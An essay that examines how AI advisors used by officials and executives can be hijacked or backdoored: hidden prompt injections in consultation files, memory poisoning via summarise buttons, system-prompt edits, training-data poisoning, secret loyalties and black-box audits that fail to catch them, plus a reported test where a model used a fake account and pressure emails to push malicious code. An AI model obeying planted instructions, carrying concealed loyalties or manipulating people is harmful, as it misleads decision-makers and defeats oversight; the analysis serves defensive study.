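# Hijacked and backdoored AI advisors as a way to influence officials

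## How AI systems came to advise officials and executives, and how advice can be tampered with

An AI advisor is an AI system that informs a decision but has no power to make it. It may research a question, summarise a file, rank options, recommend one, or draft the paper that a minister or a board will read. Most are chatbots built on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text by training on huge collections of it.

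Many of the rules for such systems concern authority. An authority limit is a department's or company's rule that reserves certain decisions for people, through written policy or technical controls that stop the software from acting alone. It leaves formal authority, the recognised right to make or carry out a decision, with a human. But someone who can alter the advice may not need formal authority to influence the decision. A compromised advisor is one whose output someone has secretly altered to serve an interest its user does not know about. How far could such an advisor steer decisions that a person still formally makes?

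### What officials and executives use AI for

Evidence on this is patchy because it depends on what governments publish and what politicians reveal. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies the social effects of automated systems, gathered what it could find for Germany, Switzerland and the UK in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots, especially Anthropic's Claude, to structure his thoughts. He gives the chatbot loose ideas, asks for a structure and two or three more ideas, reflects, and repeats this, usually four or five times. Yet when AlgorithmWatch filed a freedom-of-information request for his official prompts, the ministry answered that he had not used AI chatbots in his function as minister. Both statements may be sincere, in which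 case official records will miss much of the use that matters most.

In March 2025, after a request from *New Scientist*, the British government released seven ChatGPT prompts written by Peter Kyle, then technology secretary. His Department for Science, Innovation and Technology described them as made in his capacity as secretary of state. Most were innocuous, such as asking which podcasts to appear on and what "digital inclusion" means. In one that came closer to policy, Kyle asked why small and medium businesses were slow to adopt AI and got a 10-point list of barriers, according to *Technology secretary turns to AI for advice, FOI reveals* (Villegas, 2025). The government rejected later requests for broader lists of prompts as "vexatious".

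In-house tools are better documented. Developers designed the UK government's Redbox to search government papers and condense them into briefings, according to the BBC's *AI chatbot for civil servants moves a step closer*. In February 2025 it had about 2,000 users across the Cabinet Office, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the prime minister's office. By that summer it had over 6,000, who sent 30,000 messages a week. By October the government was winding it down, partly because Microsoft's Copilot had become free to many departments. A separate version survives at the Department for Business and Trade. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) describes a feature that critiques submissions, the papers ministers use to make decisions. One policy advisor called it "an independent pair of eyes".

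In the United States, the government promoted AI use through purchasing deals. Under a programme called OneGov, the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central buyer, signed a deal in August 2025 that offered Claude to all three branches of government for one dollar (GSA, 2025). ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were offered on similar terms. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) quotes an official who said in May 2026 that agencies had placed more than 120 orders, making the tools available to about 3.4 million people. In September 2026, GSA gave the number as roughly 3.5 million federal employees and announced a new 27-month agreement with OpenAI. By 25 November 2026, GSA's *Buy SI* page ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the agency's current term for AI) also listed offers for Perplexity and xAI's Grok.

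Those numbers count people with access. Figures for actual use vary widely depending on who is surveyed. One much-quoted figure comes from the consultancy EY (2024), which surveyed 90 senior federal professionals in June 2024 and found that 64% used an AI application daily or several times a week. Sampling error alone would be about ten points either way for a random sample of that size. *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) by Banerjee and Aarne (2026), opens with "over 60% of federal employees now using AI daily", which omits the survey's date, the respondents' seniority and the "several times a week".

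Broader surveys give lower numbers. Eagle Hill Consulting's *61 percent of government employees haven't used artificial intelligence at work* found in December 2024 that 8% of US government employees used generative AI daily. Gallup's series is probably the most consistent measure. Makridis's *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector* reports that the share of US public-sector employees who used AI at work at least a few times a year rose from 28% in the second quarter of 2024 to 43% in the last quarter of 2025, when 21% used it daily or several times a week. Senior people may well use AI more than these averages suggest. Across all levels of government, 51% of EY's mostly managerial sample reported near-daily use at a time when Gallup found that 28% of all staff used AI at least a few times a year.

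AI use looks similar on company boards. In a survey of 104 directors of US public companies, published in July 2026, 82% had used generative AI for board work in the previous six months, up from 66% in September 2025. Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce* adds that roughly 30% had used it to summarise board papers and that 54% had no company guidance on such use. *How boards are using AI today* (Cooper and Morrison, 2026) reports another survey, published the same month, in which most respondents were unsure whether their companies' directors used such tools.

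*AI in the Norwegian Boardroom* (Lang, Lien and Timmermans, 2026) reports 777 usable responses from board members in January and February 2026. About three in four of those who answered the question had at least tried AI in board work. This is an upper bound, since people interested in AI were more likely to respond. While 53% were comfortable with AI as decision support, only 13% were comfortable with it as a decision-maker. Board members trust the same boundary as governments do, which is that software may advise as long as a person decides.

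### One briefing note, from question to decision

Suppose an official at Britain's Department for Business and Trade (DBT) uses Redbox, an AI tool, to help write a note advising a minister on whether to accept another country's product safety standards. This example is invented, but DBT did test a version of Redbox in early 2025 and published a detailed record of it.

The official uploads some files and types a prompt, but even the wording of the prompt may come from someone else. Some government guidance offers sample prompts to copy, and some web links open an assistant with a prompt already filled in.

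Before an official's question reaches the model, the software can add text that the official never sees. This text, often called a system prompt, contains the operator's standing instructions on the tone, format and limits of every answer. One extra sentence telling the model to treat a certain trade body's figures as authoritative could bias every note the department writes with the software. The people who maintain the software can make such a change. At DBT, they included outside contractors, who all had security clearance and made up less than half of the development team.

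An assistant may also draw on memory. The Cabinet Office's Redbox kept a history of each session, and many commercial assistants store facts and preferences between conversations. Memory poisoning means planting a false fact or instruction in that store. Cloud Wars retells an invented example from Microsoft's security researchers, in which a finance chief clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog post. The button contains a hidden instruction to favour a certain cloud supplier. Weeks later, the finance chief asks the assistant to compare suppliers, and its detailed analysis strongly recommends that supplier. The finance chief then commits millions to the deal.

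Next the tool looks for relevant documents. Redbox cut each file into passages and turned each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that stands for its meaning. To find passages that bear on a question, a system of this type turns the question into a vector *q* as well and compares it with each passage's vector *d* by their cosine similarity:

cos θ = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

A value of 1 means that the two lists point the same way, and 0 means that they have nothing in common. DBT set the minimum at 0.65. This filter tests only for relevance, so a planted passage on the right subject would pass as easily as a sound one. The tool could also fetch text from GOV.UK and from Wikipedia, which almost anyone can edit.

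In prompt injection, an attacker places text where an AI system will read it, so that the system follows the text as if it were an instruction from its user. Retrieved documents are the natural route for this. A foreign manufacturers' association might send in a consultation response that contains an instruction, in white type on a white page, for any AI summarising the file to leave out the injury statistics. The official reading the document would not see the instruction. Language models are vulnerable to this because they do not separate instructions from other data, according to a Center for Internet Security report covered in Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use*.

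All of this then goes to the model. DBT used Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet through Amazon's cloud, so the two deepest points of attack, the model's training data and its weights, lay outside the department. Data poisoning means adding material to the training data to change how the model later behaves. For instance, a government might fill the public web with plausible articles that call a rival's safety testing unreliable, hoping that models trained on them will repeat the claim as common knowledge. The weights are the billions of numbers that hold what the model has learned. Someone with access to them could retrain the model, or replace all the weights with a doctored copy, which Banerjee and Aarne call a model swap.

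Attacks on data or weights can slant a model's advice generally or have a narrower effect. A backdoor is hidden behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present. For example, a backdoored advisor might write balanced notes on every tender except those that name a certain supplier. A secret loyalty is an undisclosed disposition, deliberately put into a model, to advance the interests of a particular actor, called its principal. A model with a secret loyalty needs no trigger and acts on that loyalty whenever it has an opportunity. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* gives the example of a model that is "blind" to intelligence that would incriminate its principal. According to Banerjee and Aarne, backdoors and secret loyalties differ mainly in how capable the model is. The same poisoning technique that gives a weaker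 model a crude trigger might give a stronger one the ability to plan on its principal's behalf and avoid detection.

The tool returns a draft with citations. The official checks them, edits the text and sends it to the minister. DBT wrote that the user has "complete control over the decision making", but also that the tool's outputs "may influence and shape" the process. DSIT, in its record of the sister version, wrote that the tool had no integration with decision-making. DBT's account is more realistic, because checking citations will catch an invented source but won't show the official a true paragraph that the summary left out.

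### Tampering, error and bias

AI advice can be wrong even when nobody has tampered with it. Chatbots make mistakes, including confidently stating things that are false. After the US government announced new tariffs in April 2025, observers worked out the formula behind them and found that several chatbots gave the same one when asked how to solve trade deficits, with warnings that it was simplistic. AlgorithmWatch admits that nobody can prove a connection. If there was one, AI shaped policy without an adversary's involvement.

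Ordinary bias is harder to notice. Models tend to adapt their answers to what the user seems to want. In small tests by AlgorithmWatch, changing the politician's name and concerns in the request could reverse a model's answer about which position the evidence supported. A model can also pick up goals in training that its developers never intended. Banerjee and Aarne count such models among the possible attackers, since a model that helps build its successor could tamper with the successor's training. But no one directs such a model, so looking for a person behind it would waste time.

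These cases may look identical to the reader, so a slanted note can pass for a mediocre one. Ordinary errors recur without favouring anyone in particular, and people who see them regularly can learn to watch for them. An attacker can instead wait for the one occasion that matters and, if the target uses a commercial model, practise on the same product until the result looks unremarkable.

### Who might do it, and what access they need

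Banerjee and Aarne rate states as the most likely to attack a model. States have money, knowledge of unpublished software flaws, and intelligence services that can recruit a company's staff, so in principle they can reach every point on the note's path. If discovered, they would face diplomatic damage and perhaps retaliation. They can also work from outside the company by putting poisoned text on the public web, though they cannot control whether it gets past a developer's filters. Terrorist groups could try a crude version of this.

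Company insiders can tamper with a model without breaking in. The data that developers use to refine a model's behaviour after its initial training comes mostly from private sources, so poisoning it generally takes an insider. Engineers handle that data directly, and senior executives can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. An operator's staff or contractors could also change the model's standing instructions without altering the model itself.

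Firms seeking sales need the least access, sometimes only a web page that the target will visit. Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to plant recommendations for their own products in AI systems' stored memory. Banerjee and Aarne discount attackers who want money, reasoning that corrupting a model takes too much skill for too little return. That seems right for weights and training data, but it does not apply to stored memory.

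The people in charge of an AI advisor could also tamper with its advice. A developer, for example, could make it favour the developer's own interests. The Foundation for American Innovation points to the US executive branch as another possible source of tampering, because it houses the agencies able to test models for hidden loyalties and has great leverage over the companies that build them.

### Three views and five questions

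There are roughly three views of the danger. Some people think that limiting an AI advisor's authority offers little protection once its advice is compromised, because whoever controls what a decision-maker reads can influence the decision without having the right to make it. Others reply that governments and companies have always had mistaken, biased and occasionally treacherous advisors, and that ordinary safeguards such as second sources, access controls and human review can contain the risk from AI advisors too. A third group thinks the greater danger comes from the advisor's owners and overseers, who can shape its output without having to break into the system.

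They part on five questions:

- Can an outsider tamper with an AI advisor while it is in use? If a planted document is enough, the list of possible attackers is very long.
- Can someone train a hidden bias into an advisor, and how precisely can they aim it?
- Would testing reveal a compromised advisor, and does the answer depend on whether the testers can examine the model's internal workings or only question it?
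- Does tilted advice change what decision-makers do, or do experienced people discount it?
- Which safeguards protect the advice itself, and not only the decision that follows from it?

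## The case that limits on authority do not protect against a compromised advisor

Authority limits settle who may decide. The worry about a compromised advisor is that it does its damage earlier, while the person who will decide is still reading. As a list of premises, the argument is short:

1. An authority limit governs what an AI system may do.
2. Advice works by changing what a person believes.
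3. That person then makes the decision, using authority they really do have.
4. So whoever secretly alters the advice can change the decision without breaching the limit.

The steps come from different writers, most of whom were thinking about something other than ministers' briefings.

### Who supports each step

The first premise follows from what an authority limit is. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for dividing research work between people and AI, treats authority as specific to each action, so the same software may be allowed to recommend but not to approve. It also notes that anyone who controls which evidence or alternatives people see can shape a decision without being allowed to approve it.

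According to a review by Kamenica (2019), the three broad ways to change what people do are to alter their incentives, make an action easier for them, or give them information. An advisor gives information, and has many opportunities to do so selectively. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that when a staffer asks a chatbot for policy options, one of them has to come first. A first draft can also steer a memo even if the staffer revises it heavily. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that the influence can start even earlier, when software defines what the decision is about by turning need into a predicted cost or merit into a score.

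Banerjee and Aarne describe hypothetical scenarios involving an adversary, in which intelligence analysts use tools that systematically underestimate a rival's capabilities and policymakers receive briefings that favor the rival's interests.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel et al., 2024) argues that a person who delegates part of a decision to an assistant also delegates it to whoever actually controls the assistant. A malicious controller can use small nudges to push the user toward bad choices without anything that looks like an attack, and the nudging might even be legal. The paper contrasts this with hacking and prompt injection, so it seems to have in mind an assistant whose controller was malicious from the start. Someone who plants a false document does attack the advisor, but the official who reads the result still makes a valid decision.

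Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, give an example of an attack that crosses no boundary. An AI assistant summarises alerts for a security team and rates how serious they are. An attacker plants instructions in material that the assistant later retrieves. The assistant then downgrades a serious incident, and no human analyst hears of it. A conventional penetration test, in which testers try to break into a system, could miss this because nobody has stolen a password or altered a database. Allahbakhsh and colleagues therefore want testers to count a system as penetrated whenever an attacker can feasibly make the AI behave in a way that defeats the system's purpose.

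They compare one form of the problem to the "confused deputy", a program with legitimate privileges that someone tricks into misusing them. Their deputy is an AI agent with access to tools, but a compromised advisor can put an official in the same position by tricking them into misusing their authority.

A recent incident followed a similar route, although nobody had tampered with the model. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get a maintainer to accept malicious code into an open-source project. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, report that the model endorsed its own submission from a second fake account and sent emails pressing the maintainer to approve it. People were vigilant and the attempt failed. Levy and colleagues conclude that a model might refuse to carry out a harmful act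 itself yet readily persuade a person to do it, with the same result, and this applies to advisors too.

### Does anyone think the limits do nothing?

None of these writers takes the argument as far as saying that authority limits are worthless against a compromised advisor. Banerjee and Aarne call for several layers of defence. Levy and colleagues want tighter permissions for AI systems, and rules that require more than one person to authorise steps such as transferring a model's weights. Allahbakhsh and colleagues list restricted tool permissions and human confirmation among the useful defences. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that people can cause severe harm through systems with little autonomy, but they still discuss limits on autonomy and access as safeguards.

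The closest argument to the strong form of this case is about weapons. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* calls real-time human override "structurally fragile", because in fast-moving situations the operator faces the same gaps in information as the system and can process far less data. This argument concerns system error under time pressure, with no adversary involved, and it leaves room for human control at other stages, such as design. EDPS (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor, makes the milder point that adding a human to an automated decision process is no guarantee in itself.

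The claim worth testing is the weaker one that limiting an advisor's authority does not by itself protect a decision when the person making it depends on the advice. Economists worked out much of the reasoning for human subordinates in the 1990s.

### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. The party with formal authority often lacks real authority. Shareholders have limited control over their board, and top executives may dominate the board but often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose.

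Their model has a superior and a subordinate who must choose one project or none. All the projects look alike at first, and some are bad enough that picking blindly would be worse than doing nothing. Both can investigate. The superior has probability *E* of learning what every project would yield, and otherwise learns nothing. The subordinate has probability *e* of learning the same, and otherwise learns nothing.

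If the superior is informed, she picks her own favourite, which is worth *B* to her. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends his favourite, which is worth α*B* to her on average. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the recommendation serves her interests as well as his. She accepts, because a project chosen partly for someone else's benefit still beats doing nothing, and she has no way to find a better one. Her expected payoff, after the cost *g*(*E*) of investigating, is

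*E* · *B* + (1 − *E*) · *e* · α*B* − *g*(*E*)

The second term covers the cases in which the subordinate in effect decides, which happen with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. If the superior fully understands one case in five and the subordinate is always informed, the subordinate has real authority in 80% of cases without having any right to decide and without anyone breaking a rule.

Aghion and Tirole argue that overload and urgency both increase this share. An overloaded superior has formal authority over too many matters to spend much time on each. When a decision is urgent, she investigates only briefly, and if she trusts the subordinate enough, she doesn't check at all. Both conditions are common in ministers' offices.

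Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies this idea to AI, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the final sign-off. Park thinks language models are more likely to do so than older forecasting software, because they present a proposed action with a plausible justification, in a form that suits a busy manager. The paper's experiments measure how far a model shifts its recommendations when the context changes. They don't test whether managers defer to the model, and Park relies on theory for that part of the argument.

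Aghion and Tirole's theory also leaves out the possibility that matters most here, which is that the superior is wrong about how far her subordinate's interests differ from hers. In their model she knows the difference, and would stop deferring if it were too large. Her gain from investigating is proportional to (1 − α*e*)*B*, so she looks harder when she trusts the subordinate less. Suppose an AI advisor is always informed (*e* = 1) and an official believes that α is 0.9. Investigating then seems worth 0.1*B*. If someone has secretly tampered with the advisor so that α is really 0.5, investigating is worth 0.5*B*, five times as much, but the official doesn't know this and checks no more than before.

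### A worked example

Suppose an official considers a long series of proposed measures, 30% of which are good. The official approves a measure if the probability that it is good is at least 0.5, which treats a wrong approval and a wrong rejection as equally bad. Without advice, the official would reject every measure and be wrong 30% of the time.

An honest but imperfect advisor recommends 90% of good measures and 10% of bad ones. Recommended good measures make up 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% of all cases, and recommended bad ones make up 0.7 × 0.1 = 7%. The official follows the advice and so approves 34% of measures. To see why following it is sensible, take the probability that a recommended measure is good, which by Bayes' rule is

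0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07) ≈ 0.79

Now someone tampers with the advisor so that it recommends 40% of bad measures, and changes nothing else. Bad measures that it recommends now make up 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% of all measures, and the official approves 55% of measures in total. The official still believes that a recommended measure is good with probability 0.79, having seen no reason to think otherwise. The true probability is now 0.27 / 0.55, or about 0.49, so more than half of the approvals are wrong.

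That is just under the official's threshold, so an official who knew about the tampering would reject every recommended measure. The compromised advisor is slightly worse than no advisor, because the official now makes a mistake in 31% of cases (28% wrong approvals, plus 3% in which the advisor fails to recommend a good measure). Yet the official read the advice, applied a reasonable standard and used valid authority every time. An auditor who checked only that a person had made each decision would find nothing wrong.

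### What secrecy adds

Slanted advice is not new, and officials who know where it comes from can allow for the slant. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) works out how far someone can sway a rational decision-maker who knows the advice's source. In its example, a judge believes that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A prosecutor who wants convictions chooses how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but must report the outcome honestly. The judge can see how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

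The prosecutor's best design incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty. The prosecutor has this much influence even though the judge understands exactly what the prosecutor is doing.

But 60% is also a ceiling. Put in terms of the official, let *A* be the share of measures approved. Each approval requires a probability of at least 0.5 that the measure is good, so good measures must make up at least half of *A*. Only 30% of all measures are good. Hence

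0.5 × *A* ≤ 0.3, so *A* ≤ 0.6

No rule for recommending measures can exceed this ceiling if the official knows the rule. At the ceiling, the official is wrong 30% of the time, the same as with no advice. Information can't make people worse off on average if they understand how it is produced, because they can always ignore it.

Secret tampering removes that protection. According to Kamenica's review, the theory deals with decision-makers who understand how information is generated. Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that the sender can't distort or conceal a result once it is known. Neither assumption holds when an attacker has secretly altered the advisor. If the advisor recommended every measure, a trusting official would approve them all, and 70% of the approvals would be wrong.

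| Advice the official receives | Measures approved | Wrong approvals | Good measures rejected | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| Honest | 34% | 7% | 3% | 10% |
| Slanted as far as possible, official knows the rule | 60% | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| Secretly altered to recommend 40% of bad measures | 55% | 28% | 3% | 31% |
| Secretly altered to recommend everything | 100% | 70% | 0% | 70% |

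*All figures are shares of all measures considered.*

The advisor in the basic example gets approval for 55% of measures, which is below the ceiling, using a rule that an informed official would ignore completely. Secrecy helps the attacker because the official keeps responding to advice that no longer warrants it.

In this example, general suspicion of the advisor helps surprisingly little. If the official thinks there is a 50% chance that someone has altered the advisor to recommend 40% of bad measures, the official would still put the probability that a recommended measure is good at about 0.61, and approve it. The suspicion would have to exceed 95% before it changed any decisions. An attacker who makes the advisor recommend more bad measures runs more risk. If the official suspected that the advisor had been altered to recommend everything, a suspicion of just over one in three would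 be enough to make its recommendations worthless.

### How much depends on having no other source?

The argument so far assumes that the official has only the recommendation to go on. The first and third premises don't depend on this assumption, because the scope of an authority limit and the validity of the official's authority stay the same whatever else the official reads. The second premise does depend on it, because advice changes beliefs a great deal when people know little and much less when they know a lot.

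The official's existing knowledge protects some decisions from an attacker. An honest advisor is nine times as likely to recommend a good measure as a bad one, so the official treats each recommendation as fairly strong evidence. A recommendation is enough to win approval for any measure that the official already thought at least 10% likely to be good, but not for one the official thought less likely than that. Withholding a recommendation can likewise block any measure that the official thought less than 90% likely to be good. Experienced officials may have opinions outside this 10% to 90% range on the subjects they know best, but they probably won't on new or highly technical questions, which are the ones on which people most want advice.

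Wrong approvals fall in proportion to the share of recommended measures that the official investigates independently. If the official fully investigated half of them, wrong approvals in the tampered case would fall from 28% to 14%. To reach the 7% that an honest advisor produces, the official would have to fully investigate three-quarters of them. That is a lot of work for someone who believes the advisor is right 79% of the time, and it would leave little reason to have an advisor.

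*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) offers a way to build another source into the decision itself. It treats the final choice as a weighted average of the AI's recommendation and that of an independently validated reference process:

final choice = *w* × AI recommendation + (1 − *w*) × reference recommendation

If the AI's proposed budget has a weight *w* of 0.3, an attacker who inflates it by £10 million raises the final figure by only £3 million. This weighting suits quantities better than yes-or-no decisions, and it depends heavily on the reference figure being independent. If that figure comes from the same poisoned documents, or from a second advisor built on the same model, both numbers move together.

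Experience might also make an official suspicious. An official who knows that an honest advisor would recommend about 7 measures in 20 might wonder why this one has recommended 11, since an honest advisor would recommend 11 or more only about 4% of the time. But this comparison catches only an attacker who tampers with the advice on every measure. If the altered rule applied to just one measure in 20, say those that affect a certain supplier, the overall share of recommended measures would rise from 34% to 35%, which nobody would notice. The outcomes of approved measures might eventually reveal the problem, but in many areas of policy that takes years.

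The example also assumes that officials follow advice as faithfully as a textbook says they should, which experiments would need to test. For now there are some expert guesses about a related danger, a misaligned AI trying to persuade people inside an AI company. Levy and colleagues asked eight researchers how much more likely a decision that weakens human control would be if the AI were scheming than if it were not. The researchers' answers averaged around 20 to 30 percentage points but varied widely. On whether an engineer would accept vulnerable code, one researcher put the increase below 5 points, because automated monitors would catch the flaw anyway. Others put it above 30, and one of them expected engineers to trust a coding assistant that is usually reliable. Eight guesses can't settle the matter, but the low estimate relied on a check that did not depend on the engineer's judgment.

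### What authority limits still prevent

Limits on authority stop any attack that doesn't rely on misleading a person. An attacker can plant an instruction to forward a confidential file or pay an invoice as easily as one to leave out a statistic. If the assistant has no permission to send files or make payments, only the omission works. Limits also slow attackers down. A compromised system with the power to approve measures could approve thousands before anyone checked, whereas a compromised advisor has to wait for an official to read each note.

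Limits on authority matter most in the worst cases. Aghion and Tirole give a reason for keeping formal authority even when a subordinate usually makes the decisions in practice, which is that the subordinate may otherwise be able to impose very bad ones in some situations. Likewise, an official who follows nearly all of an AI advisor's recommendations can still refuse one that looks outrageous. An attacker therefore has to stick to proposals that an official would find plausible, which rules out some of the most damaging ones but still leaves room for a plausible mistake that turns out to be very harmful.

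A superior can also use formal authority to demand evidence. Aghion and Tirole come close to the strong form of the argument, because in their basic model formal authority becomes "entirely ineffective" whenever the superior is uninformed. They explain in a footnote that this depends on assuming that any project the subordinate might recommend is no worse for her than doing nothing. If one of the likely projects would instead do real harm, and the subordinate can supply evidence that the superior can verify, then even though she is uninformed, she can refuse to approve anything until he shows that his proposal is not the harmful one.

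A department could similarly rule that no minister may accept another country's product safety standards until staff have checked the injury statistics at their source. If a planted instruction made the advisor leave those statistics out of its summary, approval would be delayed until staff had checked them. This rule is still a limit on authority, since it restricts when a person may approve something, but it works because it requires staff to check the evidence. A rule that required only a signature would have let the tampered summary through.

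*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* similarly argues that human approval is substantive only if the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and in practice override the recommendation or escalate it. It adds that supplying explanations or confidence scores has not reliably improved the joint performance of people and AI. Asking a compromised advisor to explain its reasoning may therefore fail to reveal the tampering, especially since whoever altered the recommendation may have altered the explanation too.

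The law sometimes covers advice as well. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and gives each its own test. The test for a recommendation examines its grounds, including whether it rests on an instruction from an untrusted source or on a document that doesn't support it, which are the faults that prompt injection produces. The book also cites the *SCHUFA* case, in which the EU's highest court considered a German agency's credit scores. When a lender simply adopted the score, the score counted in law as the decision, so an organisation can't escape the rules on automated decisions by having a person approve the result without scrutiny. But *SCHUFA* protects individuals from automated judgments about them, and it would do little for a minister whose briefing on trade policy someone had altered. Holding an advisor's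 supplier accountable also doesn't deter an attacker whom nobody has identified.

Finally, keeping authority with people makes it easier to undo a bad decision once the tampering is discovered. Aghion and Tirole discuss arrangements in which a superior lets work begin and can stop it later at some loss, which is worthwhile only if carrying on would lose more. This gives little protection when the act is irreversible, so for those decisions the protection has to come from approval beforehand. Requiring several people to approve, as Levy and colleagues suggest for the most sensitive steps, makes sense for such decisions. But two officials who have read the same tampered note will both put the probability that the measure is good at 0.79, and the second signature adds protection only if the second official knows something that the note left out.

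## The case that ordinary safeguards can contain the problem

The argument about authority assumes that someone has already altered the advisor, but some researchers doubt that attackers will often succeed in doing so. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international bodies, notes that nobody has established whether tampering with a model's development is feasible in practice, and that some researchers expect security measures to be enough to prevent it.

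### Where the claim comes from

The report's only source for that expectation is Miyazono's *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, an essay published in August 2025 by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. The report also cites the essay for the opposite view, that attackers will be able to insert hidden objectives that are hard to detect. The essay fits this pessimistic view much better. Miyazono writes that there are "no known strategies for detecting, preventing, or mitigating the attack", and gives the example of someone hijacking a system that supports democratic decisions and using it to push a slanted view of an issue or a candidate.

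Miyazono believes that money and coordination could fix the problem. The essay proposes a $250 million pilot in which red teams would try to slip harmless poison into training data and break into AI companies' systems. Blue teams would try to catch the poison and advise the companies on securing their networks, premises and staff. The precedent is Eligible Receiver 97, a US exercise that exposed weaknesses in civilian and military networks and led to the forerunner of US Cyber Command. If the pilot worked, a programme costing billions would follow. The essay therefore supports the claim that security measures could suffice once someone has built them, but it doesn't show that they will. Banerjee and Aarne recommend securing infrastructure, auditing data, auditing models and monitoring models in use, but they describe all four defences as significantly underdeveloped.

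*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* gives better reasons for optimism. Someone who plants a loyalty has to get poisoned data, a code change or edited weights into the developer's systems, and defenders control the points of entry. They can restrict access, review code and require several people to sign off on changes. An attack that gets through may still leave traces in logs, data or code history. In one exercise, auditors identified a model's hidden goal after finding the training data that had implanted it. The threat of punishment can also deter attackers, who have careers, money and freedom to lose. But, as the essay acknowledges, an attacker who knows which audits a developer uses can keep refining the attack until the model passes them.

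### What a catastrophic loyalty would need

The fullest version of the optimistic case comes, perhaps surprisingly, from one half of Banerjee and Aarne. In May 2026, Dave Banerjee argued that a secret loyalty can cause a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once:

- **Loyalty:** the attacker can train the model to be loyal in the way the attacker intends.
- **Concealment:** the model can hide its loyalty from its developer and other legitimate overseers.
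- **Capability:** the model is clever enough, and people use it in the right places, to advance its principal's goals.

Banerjee thinks attackers can already meet the loyalty condition, or nearly can, and will meet the capability condition once AI can automate AI research. Concealment is the least certain condition. But tilting policy advice is a much smaller aim than causing a catastrophe, and the conditions look different for it.

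An attempt to instil loyalty can fail if the model learns something broader than the attacker intended. Banerjee imagines North Korea trying to make Claude nudge conversations about sanctions and nuclear policy towards Pyongyang's framing. The model might instead come to favour authoritarian governments everywhere, which would expose the tampering. This example is about tilted policy advice, so an attacker who wants only that must still keep the model from learning too broad a bias. That is easier than instilling full loyalty, because the attacker needs a slant on only a few subjects and the model doesn't have to work out what Kim Jong Un would want in unfamiliar situations. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* (Kwon, 2026) describes a large gap between warm feelings towards a country and covert strategic work on its behalf.

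On concealment, Banerjee compares a closely monitored model to a sleeper agent permanently wired to a brain scanner while a team watches for suspicious thoughts. Developers can read the model's written reasoning and deny it any private channel of communication. These measures should help against a model that plots, but a model can also learn to give one supplier's evidence more weight without any plotting, and its reasoning may then read like ordinary judgment.

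A crude slant is easier to catch, though. Banerjee and Aarne consider constant political bias the least concerning kind of subversion, because evaluators can expose it by questioning the model repeatedly on sensitive topics. They worry more about backdoors, which can stay dormant during tests. They also concede that assessing bias involves subjective judgment about what is neutral and easily becomes politicised. A mild slant might therefore remain even after someone notices it, because people disagree about whether it is bias.

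The capability condition is the least reassuring. Banerjee writes that catastrophe might become possible if AI can automate AI research, persuade people at a superhuman level, or control robots or other physical systems. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* sets a similar threshold, at AI that matches human experts in AI research. But an AI that can write a competent briefing can also slant one, and officials already use AI advisors that can do this. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* argues that robust monitoring can restrict a disloyal model to "subtle, low-stakes actions". This is reassuring about coups, but the model could still leave a paragraph out of a briefing, because most monitors would treat that as a subtle, low-stakes action.

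### Five advantages for defenders

Banerjee also gives five reasons why secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, in which a model picks up unintended goals during training.

The method used to plant a loyalty may also help defenders find it. Defenders with as much skill and computing power as the attacker can run the same procedure, study the traces it leaves, and look for them in other models. Attackers will often want to check that their work succeeded, so some test must reveal it. Banerjee calls this a weak claim and argues only that such a method is possible. The argument seems stronger for planted documents and false memories, because the tampered text may stay on file where anyone who looks can find it. It is weaker for backdoors, because the attacker can check the work with a trigger that nobody else knows.

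Banerjee also thinks that companies can monitor the people who would give the orders. Training a sophisticated loyalty will probably be too hard for one researcher without help from an automated AI researcher, so at some point the attacker has to tell that system what to do in more or less plain language, and the company can monitor such messages. This monitoring does little to prevent tilted advice. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained narrow loyalties into models with as few as 1.5 billion parameters, and testers who could only question the models failed to identify the loyalties under realistic conditions. An outsider who submits a doctored consultation response doesn't have to instruct a company's AI researcher, and neither does a contractor who edits a system prompt. *Secretly Loyal AIs* lists editing the system prompt among the ways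 to create a loyalty, and rates a disguised clause as more plausible than one in plain text.

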